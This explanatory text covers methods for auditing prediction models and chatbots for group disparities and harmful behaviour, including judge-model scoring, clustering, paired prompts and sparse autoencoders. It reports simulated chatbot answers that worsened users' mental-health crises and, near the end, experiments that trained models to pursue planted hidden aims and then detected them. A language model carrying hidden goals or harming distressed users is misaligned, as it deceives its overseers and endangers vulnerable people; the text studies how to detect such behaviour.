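Even a correct split doesn't identify what caused an outcome shift. Feng and colleagues list several possible causes, including a real difference in how features relate to outcomes, different measurement errors, different definitions of the outcome and a missing feature.

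### Why the best possible predictor can have a gap

Suppose that in both group A and group B, patients with mild symptoms have a 5% risk of a disease and patients with severe symptoms have a 40% risk. If symptoms are the only information available, the most accurate model predicts "no disease" for everyone. It is wrong for 5% of patients with mild symptoms and 40% of those with severe symptoms. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have severe symptoms, the error rate is 12% for group A and 26% for group B, and no model using only symptoms could lower either rate.

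Pfohl and colleagues examine several ways in which groups can differ. In each case, even a predictor that always gives the true probability of the outcome can perform better for one group than another. A gap alone therefore doesn't show that the model is defective. Closing the gap in the example would require either more informative features or making predictions worse for group A.

Which comparison is fair depends on how the data arose.

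| How the groups differ | Example | Whom to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Features differ, but the same features carry the same risk | One group is older, but risk at each age is the same | People with the same features |
| The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both | A disease is more common in one group but causes the same signs | People with the same true outcome |
| The same features carry different risks | The same symptom indicates a higher risk in one group | People with the same predicted risk |

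Equalized odds compares people with the same true outcome. This suits the second row if the model doesn't use group membership, but in the other two rows even the best predictor may fail the comparison. Comparing people with the same predicted risk shows whether a score of 20%, for example, means a 20% risk in each group. In the third row, the best predictor passes this check only if it uses group membership.

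To compare people with the same features, Pfohl and colleagues weight the whole population so that its mix of features matches one group's, then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. In census data from California, differences in features explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for a model of income than for a model of public health insurance.

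This comparison can make a poor model look acceptable. Suppose a different model predicts "disease" for every patient with severe symptoms, so it is wrong about 60% of them in both groups. Comparing patients with the same symptoms would show no gap, even though a better model exists. The comparison can also mislead when the two groups hardly overlap, because the weighted population then consists almost entirely of the group under examination. The auditor is then comparing the group with itself and will find no gap, whatever caused the original one.

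### Can an unavoidable gap be unjust to act on?

Pfohl and colleagues leave this question open, since fairness also depends on what people do with the predictions. Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that predictions have their own standard of justice, separate from the one for decisions. A model meets this standard only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They consider a gap less serious if it has an innocent statistical cause and more serious if it results from training on data shaped by past injustice. For example, if group B has more severe symptoms because its members were denied treatment, the mix of mild and severe cases may explain the gap without making its cause innocent.

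Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, argue that even accurate evidence can be wrong to act on. They compare two systems that send police to the same neighbourhoods. One uses past crime data, and the other uses evenly distributed cameras that record crimes as they happen. Both expose innocent residents of minority neighbourhoods to more stops and searches. But the researchers consider the system based on past data less fair, and argue that equalising the two systems' false positive rates would not remove this difference in fairness.

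Loi and colleagues test whether evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Camera footage would still show who committed a crime, but past crime locations would often be less informative if segregation and disinvestment had not concentrated crime in certain areas, although a busy station might still attract pickpockets. They conclude that people should be more cautious about using evidence that fails this test to punish or restrict anyone.

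Applying the test requires a judgement about what a more just society would look like, which performance data can't provide. The argument also relies on the intuition that the cameras are fairer. Deborah Hellman argues that relying on evidence that reflects past injustice compounds the original wrong. Loi and colleagues acknowledge that this objection applies to both systems.

### Two causes of the same slice

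Suppose an auditor finds a slice of 1,000 X-rays from one clinic. The model's prediction differs from the recorded diagnosis in 18% of them, compared with 10% elsewhere. The model may be using a shortcut, such as a marker that this clinic puts on its images, or the clinic may record more diagnoses incorrectly. In these causal diagrams, an arrow means that one thing affects another:

**Shortcut:** clinic → marker → prediction → apparent error ← recorded diagnosis ← disease

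**Noisier labels:** clinic → labelling mistakes → recorded diagnosis → apparent error ← prediction ← disease

If the marker is responsible and the recorded diagnoses are correct, the model is wrong about 180 patients. If the labels are responsible, the model may be wrong about only 100 patients, the same rate as elsewhere. Suppose 10% of the clinic's diagnoses are also wrong, independently of the model's errors. With only two possible diagnoses, an apparent error occurs when either the model or the label is wrong, but not both:

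0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18%

The slice has the same size, error rate and description in both situations. If the auditor's features leave out the marker, both can also look like outcome shift. More X-rays with labels from the same clinic would only make the 18% estimate more precise. Pfohl and colleagues point out that some biases in measurement or data collection are undetectable from the observed data without knowledge of how they arose.

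To help distinguish the two causes, the auditor could get more reliable diagnoses from follow-up scans, or from radiologists who review the X-rays without seeing the predictions or the original labels. These diagnoses should confirm all 180 errors if the marker is responsible, whereas about 90 of the 180 predictions should be correct if the labels are responsible. The auditor should also review some of the apparent successes, because if the labels are responsible, both the model and the label would be wrong in about ten of the successes.

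Removing the marker from copies of the images, as researchers did with chest drains, would provide separate evidence. Both tests may reveal a problem, since a clinic's images can have both a misleading marker and unreliable labels.

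## Finding clusters of harmful behaviour in language models

When someone asks a chatbot what to do about a jealous husband, there is no single correct answer, so a person or another model has to score how harmful the chatbot's answer is.

The auditor also has to decide what to embed. Embedding the prompts groups similar requests, and embedding the answers groups answers with similar content. Embedding the model's internal activations groups answers the model produced in similar ways.

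### Scoring harm with a judge model

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) starts from 18 reported cases in which chatbots contributed to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five scenarios for each of 24 combinations of age, sex and income, 2,160 in total. For each scenario, it also wrote the messages of a user whose condition worsens in stages. GPT-5, Gemma 3, Llama 4 Maverick and Euryale, a model popular for role play, then answered these messages.

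GPT-5-mini judged the answers, labelling 53% as improving the situation, 10% as neutral and 37% as making it worse. It received a description of the scenario but not the earlier conversation. The description included the user's age, sex and income, and the harm the scenario was built around, any of which could have influenced the score. The researchers did not compare the scores with clinicians' judgements, and they acknowledge that GPT-5-mini may favour models from its developer, OpenAI.

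A judge's mistakes can create a gap between groups. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are harmful whichever of two dialects the user writes in, and the judge detects 90% of the harmful answers in both. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless answers in one dialect and 15% in the other, the measured harm rates are

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 5% = 13.5%

0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 15% = 22.5%

The nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge. People can check for this by scoring a random sample of answers from each group without seeing the judge's scores.

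### Why clusters of answers follow topics

Suppose an auditor embeds four answers.

| Answer | Topic | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dieting | Praises the user for skipping meals |
| 2 | Dieting | Suggests seeing a doctor |
| 3 | Gambling | Praises the user for betting their savings |
| 4 | Gambling | Suggests calling a helpline |

A text encoder will probably place answers 1 and 2 together because both are about food, and answers 3 and 4 together because both are about betting. Each cluster then contains one harmful answer and one harmless one. Answers 1 and 3 each praise a dangerous plan, which is the behaviour the auditor wants to find, but they end up in different clusters.

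A topic can also have a high harm rate because of the prompts the auditor tried. Suppose the chatbot gives harmful answers to 50% of provocative prompts and 5% of ordinary ones, whatever the topic.

| Topic | Provocative prompts | Ordinary prompts | Harmful answers | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dieting | 160 | 40 | 82 | 41% |
| Gambling | 40 | 160 | 28 | 14% |

The dieting cluster looks three times as dangerous as the other, although the chatbot behaves the same way on both topics. If each cluster had equal numbers of provocative and ordinary prompts, both rates would be 27.5%.

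The clusters in the simulation study also largely followed topics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues embedded each of the 51,693 harmful answers together with the user's message. They applied k-means once to get four clusters, then again within each to get 15 in total. Homicide scenarios made up 87% of one of the four clusters, and anorexia scenarios made up 94% of another. The second round apparently split one behaviour by topic. GPT-5-mini, which also named the clusters, gave three of the 15 the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", although one contained mostly psychosis scenarios, another mostly addiction, and the third mostly suicide and depression.

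A behaviour can form its own cluster if the wording hardly varies. One cluster contained 810 answers, 98% of them from Llama, that mostly repeated "I can't help with that" to people in distress.

These clusters contain only harmful answers, so their sizes don't show how often each topic leads to harm. To measure that, the researchers clustered the scenarios and counted all the answers. The models made things worse in 58% of answers in the worst cluster, which was mainly about homicide, and in 22% in the best, which was mainly about depression. But the user's messages also differed between these clusters, so the models may not be inherently worse at handling talk of violence. A UMAP plot can't confirm that the patterns in the harmful answers weren't artefacts of the clustering, although the researchers took the separation of the clusters on one as confirmation.

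### Changing only the group

To compare groups fairly, an auditor can write each prompt in two versions that differ only in the group mentioned, for example "My wife wants to go back to work" and "My husband wants to go back to work". Let h(t, a) be 1 if the answer to prompt t is harmful when it mentions group a, and 0 otherwise. With n pairs of prompts, the gap between groups a and b is

(1/n) × Σ [h(t, a) − h(t, b)]

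Every topic and every degree of provocation appears equally often in both groups, so the choice of prompts can't create the gap by itself.

Suppose an auditor tries 200 pairs of prompts. Both answers are harmful in 30 pairs, only the answer about the husband in 8, only the answer about the wife in 22, and neither in 140. The harm rate is therefore 19% for the husband and 26% for the wife. If the group made no difference, the 30 pairs with exactly one harmful answer should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time. The auditor should collect several answers to each version, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time.

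Clustering can still help the auditor find the subjects on which a person's group affects the model's responses. The auditor can embed the prompts with the group left out, cluster them and rank the clusters by how much the responses differ between versions for different groups. However, a changed word can convey more than the intended difference. For example, a first name can suggest a person's age or class as well as their sex. Some differences in responses are also appropriate, such as those in advice about pregnancy.

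The simulation study did not use paired prompts, so comparing teenagers with adults also means comparing different stories. For example, two of its scenarios are based on the same homicide case, but in one a teenager argues with caregivers about device limits, and in the other an adult believes the neighbours are a threat.

This affects the study's results on demographic groups. Among answers that were not neutral, the odds that an answer improved the situation were 23.5% lower for elderly users than for other adults. If 59% of such answers to other adults were improvements, about 52% of those to elderly users would be. The odds were 29% higher for low-income users than for high-income users. The narrow confidence intervals suggest that the analysis treated 125,715 answers as independent, although many came from the same conversations, so the results are less certain than the intervals imply.

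### The atlas of bias in agents

In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the situation fixed and changed the person whose decision the model simulated. Their atlas contains 506 cases in which the simulated decisions differed by race, gender identity or political ideology. It groups them by the 17 categories of the American Time Use Survey, such as shopping and childcare, rather than mapping their embeddings.

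GPT-5.4 wrote a scenario with two reasonable choices for each of 804 pairings of an activity with one of the three characteristics. It then created 20 personas for each group and chose an action for each persona. The measure was the demographic parity difference:

DPD = highest group rate − lowest group rate

where a group's rate is the share of its personas who chose a given action. For example, 18 of the 20 Asian personas booked a same-day clinic appointment through an app, while none of the Native American or Pacific Islander personas did, a DPD of 0.90.

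If a scenario produced no significant difference, the program could write up to three replacements. The researchers did not correct the p-values for these repeated attempts. Even with four attempts for each of the 804 pairings, chance alone would produce only about 150 significant cases, so many of the differences must be real, though any one might not be. Because the program searched for differences, the atlas doesn't show how common they are in everyday decisions.

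Two researchers read the scenarios without knowing which characteristic each one was meant to test. They removed 26 that revealed the characteristic and three that didn't make sense. The collection scored 63.9 out of a possible 506 on an embedding-based measure of diversity, which means it is roughly as varied as 64 completely different scenarios.

The researchers also ran 306 of the cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The order of the groups' choices was broadly similar to that for GPT-5.4 in 93% and 94% of cases respectively, but for each model, the two groups that differed most were the same as for GPT-5.4 in only about 53%.

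This check is weaker than it seems because all three models used the personas that GPT-5.4 wrote. The instructions for creating a persona included the question behind the scenario, such as how the person chooses between a shared reminder system and their own routine. A persona's description could therefore already contain the answer, and any competent model would follow it. The personas also had different backgrounds and personalities, so the prompts are not strictly paired. They show which traits GPT-5.4 associates with a group, but not how an agent would treat two users who differ only in their group.

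#### What people thought of the cases

The researchers then asked 500 adults in the United States to choose which case in a pair deserved review more. When different people saw the same pair, they chose the same case 52.9% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. The combined choices still ranked some cases clearly above others. People gave priority to cases with higher stakes and to those in which every persona in a group made the same choice. They gave more priority to larger differences between groups only when the characteristic was political ideology.

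Some participants also accepted stereotypes as realistic. In one scenario, a stranger tries the front door, and 80% of female personas set off an outdoor siren, compared with 15% of male ones. One participant objected that this made women seem scared, while another thought it fitted how women would behave. Human reviewers therefore need checking as much as a judge model does. Alexander and colleagues recommend recording reviewers' disagreements.

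### Sparse autoencoders

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version of the sparse autoencoder, which turns an embedding or a list of activations into a longer list of mostly zero features:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(x − c) + b₁))

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Here x is the original list and z is the list of features. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists c, b₁ and b₂ to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x.

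Each feature has a direction, which is a column of W₂. Suppose there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and b₂ is zero. The list (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the first direction plus 1.4 times the second, but it is also twice the third. If the network may use only one feature, it has to use the third. This limit encourages the network to learn a separate feature for each combination that occurs often, and such features tend to match concepts that people recognise.

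To name a feature, a language model compares texts that strongly activate the feature with texts that don't and describes the difference. One can check this description by using it to label other texts and seeing whether the labels match the feature's values.

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are most useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. They cite a test on 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on sparse features did no better than classifiers trained on the original activations. An auditor who already suspects that a model responds to gender could start with a simpler classifier.

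### BehaviorBox

*BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. It represented each word in a large text collection by a 768-number embedding from a separate encoder and the probabilities that the two models assigned to the word. It scaled the two probabilities up to 70% of the total magnitude so that the embedding would not outweigh them.

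The autoencoder had 3,000 features. For each one, the program collected up to 50 of the words that activated it most strongly. It kept the feature if the median difference between the two probabilities was above 0.1, or if one probability was typically more than 2.7 times the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then named the features, and the researchers corrected or discarded bad names.

The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the collection much worse overall than the version without chat training, with a perplexity of 13.9 compared with 9.9 (lower is better). But this average hid differences between features. The chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features found, many of them related to narrative style.

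The researchers also tested whether such features predict what models write. They generated 500 texts with each of Llama 2 13B and OLMo 2 13B and counted eight strings, such as tabs and commas. Six differed significantly in the expected direction, though only three would pass a Bonferroni correction.

BehaviorBox measures how easily a model predicts text, but a model that easily predicts harmful text may still be unlikely to produce it for a user. To look for harmful behaviour, an auditor could replace the two models' probabilities with harm scores for their answers, but the study did not test this.

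### Linking a disparity to internal features

An auditor who applies a sparse autoencoder to a model's own activations normally has to train and interpret a new one for every model. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one set of features on several models and reuse it. If hᵢ is the list of activations in reference model i, the shared features z and the reconstructions are

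z = E(h₁, …, hₖ) and ĥᵢ = Dᵢz

For a new model with activations h, the program keeps E fixed and fits only a new matrix D. The part of h that the shared features can't reconstruct is the residual:

r = h − Dz

A second sparse autoencoder then finds features in the residual. To investigate a disparity, an auditor would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Give the model prompts that differ only in the group mentioned, and measure the gap in its answers.
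2. Look for shared features that are active on these prompts, have a strong effect on the reconstruction of the new model's activations and vary with the gap.
3. Search the residual if the shared features don't account for the gap.
4. Weaken or strengthen the suspected features while the model writes, and check whether the gap changes while unrelated answers stay the same.

To remove feature j, the program subtracts zⱼdⱼ from the activations, where dⱼ is the feature's direction in the new model. To strengthen it, the program adds a multiple of dⱼ.

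In their main experiments, Wu and Che trained Mistral and Qwen to pursue three hidden aims, one of which was to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse. These experiments did not involve a gap between demographic groups. In all six runs, the feature for the hidden aim ranked first in the residual. On Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a method that compares two models.

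Suppressing the six highest-ranked residual features lowered the rate of the planted behaviour from 100% to 0%. The rate on control prompts was 0% throughout. But Wu and Che acknowledge that suppression can make answers generic, and a model that gives only generic answers would stop promoting a dessert anyway. A stronger check would measure whether the answers were still useful.

They also found residual features in Qwen related to emergency powers and public order. When they suppressed these features, Qwen refused 64% of political prompts, down from 100%, and framed 42% of its answers on social issues around law and order, also down from 100%. Its answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather, which served as controls, hardly changed. The controls show that the model still worked, but they don't show that the change affected only the intended kind of political answer.

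A residual feature is unusual only compared with the reference models. If they all share a stereotype about women, the shared features will probably capture it, and an auditor who examines only the residual will miss it.

### A feature that varies with behaviour may not control it

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that ranking features by how strongly they vary with harmful answers does not generally reveal how large an effect changing a feature will have, or even whether that effect will be positive or negative. Changing the highest-ranked feature therefore may not have the largest effect.

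Suppose every test prompt that mentions a woman also mentions nursing, and no other prompt mentions either. A feature for women and a feature for nursing will then correlate equally with the model's salary advice. More prompts of the same kind can't show which one the model uses, because the two features never vary independently. But if the model uses only the nursing feature, removing the feature for women won't change the advice.

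Guo and colleagues estimate the effect of an intervention from the gradient of the output:

α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

H is the list of activations, Δ(H) is the change the intervention makes to it, and ∇F(H) measures how the output responds to a small change in each activation. E is the average over prompts. This estimate requires access to the model's internals, but only one extra calculation per prompt.

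They tested it on four models with tasks such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers, none of which concerned bias. When removing a single feature changed the output, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear prediction from the feature's observed relationship with the output was right in only 17% to 35% of cases. Part of this difference arose because the linear prediction used only the last position in the prompt. It therefore predicted no effect for features active only at earlier positions, which the researchers counted as wrong.

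The gradient is reliable only for fairly small changes. When Guo and colleagues strengthened features by five times their highest observed activation, the effect usually differed from the estimate by more than 50%. An auditor who plans a large change therefore has to make it and measure the result, as Wu and Che did. Their evidence that the residual features affect behaviour comes from the suppression tests and doesn't depend on the ranking that selected the features.

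Clusters of answers have a similar problem. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) collected 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each answer by its meaning and by how much each internal feature contributed to it. When they used both descriptions to cluster the answers to a question about who sang a song, the broadest clusters followed the style of the answer, such as whether the title was in bold, and the singers named varied widely within each cluster.

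The researchers then strengthened or weakened the most important features from a representative answer in each cluster. The correlation between the strength of the change and the model's preference for answers in that cluster was 0.20 to 0.35 for clusters based on both descriptions, and −0.13 to 0.05 for clusters based on meaning alone. A cluster of similar harmful answers may therefore have no common internal cause that an auditor can change.

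### What an intervention leaves open about the training data

If weakening a feature reduces the gap between the model's answers to paired prompts and leaves other answers intact, the model's output depends on that feature, at least for the prompts and strengths tested. This is better evidence of a cause inside the model than a description of its harmful answers. But other features may contribute, and the feature's name could be wrong.

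The result also doesn't show how the model acquired the feature. Suppose weakening a feature for women raises the salaries a chatbot recommends to them. The chatbot may have learned the pattern from web pages that report lower pay for women, or from raters who preferred lower figures during later training. Weakening the feature could have the same effect in both cases, but the developer would have to correct different data. Wu and Che knew where the dessert promotion came from because they had planted it, but their experiments on Qwen's political answers can't show which training examples were responsible.

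To test whether training data causes the behaviour, a developer could search the data for suspect examples, retrain the model without them and repeat the paired prompts. If retraining costs too much, influence functions can estimate which examples contributed to it.
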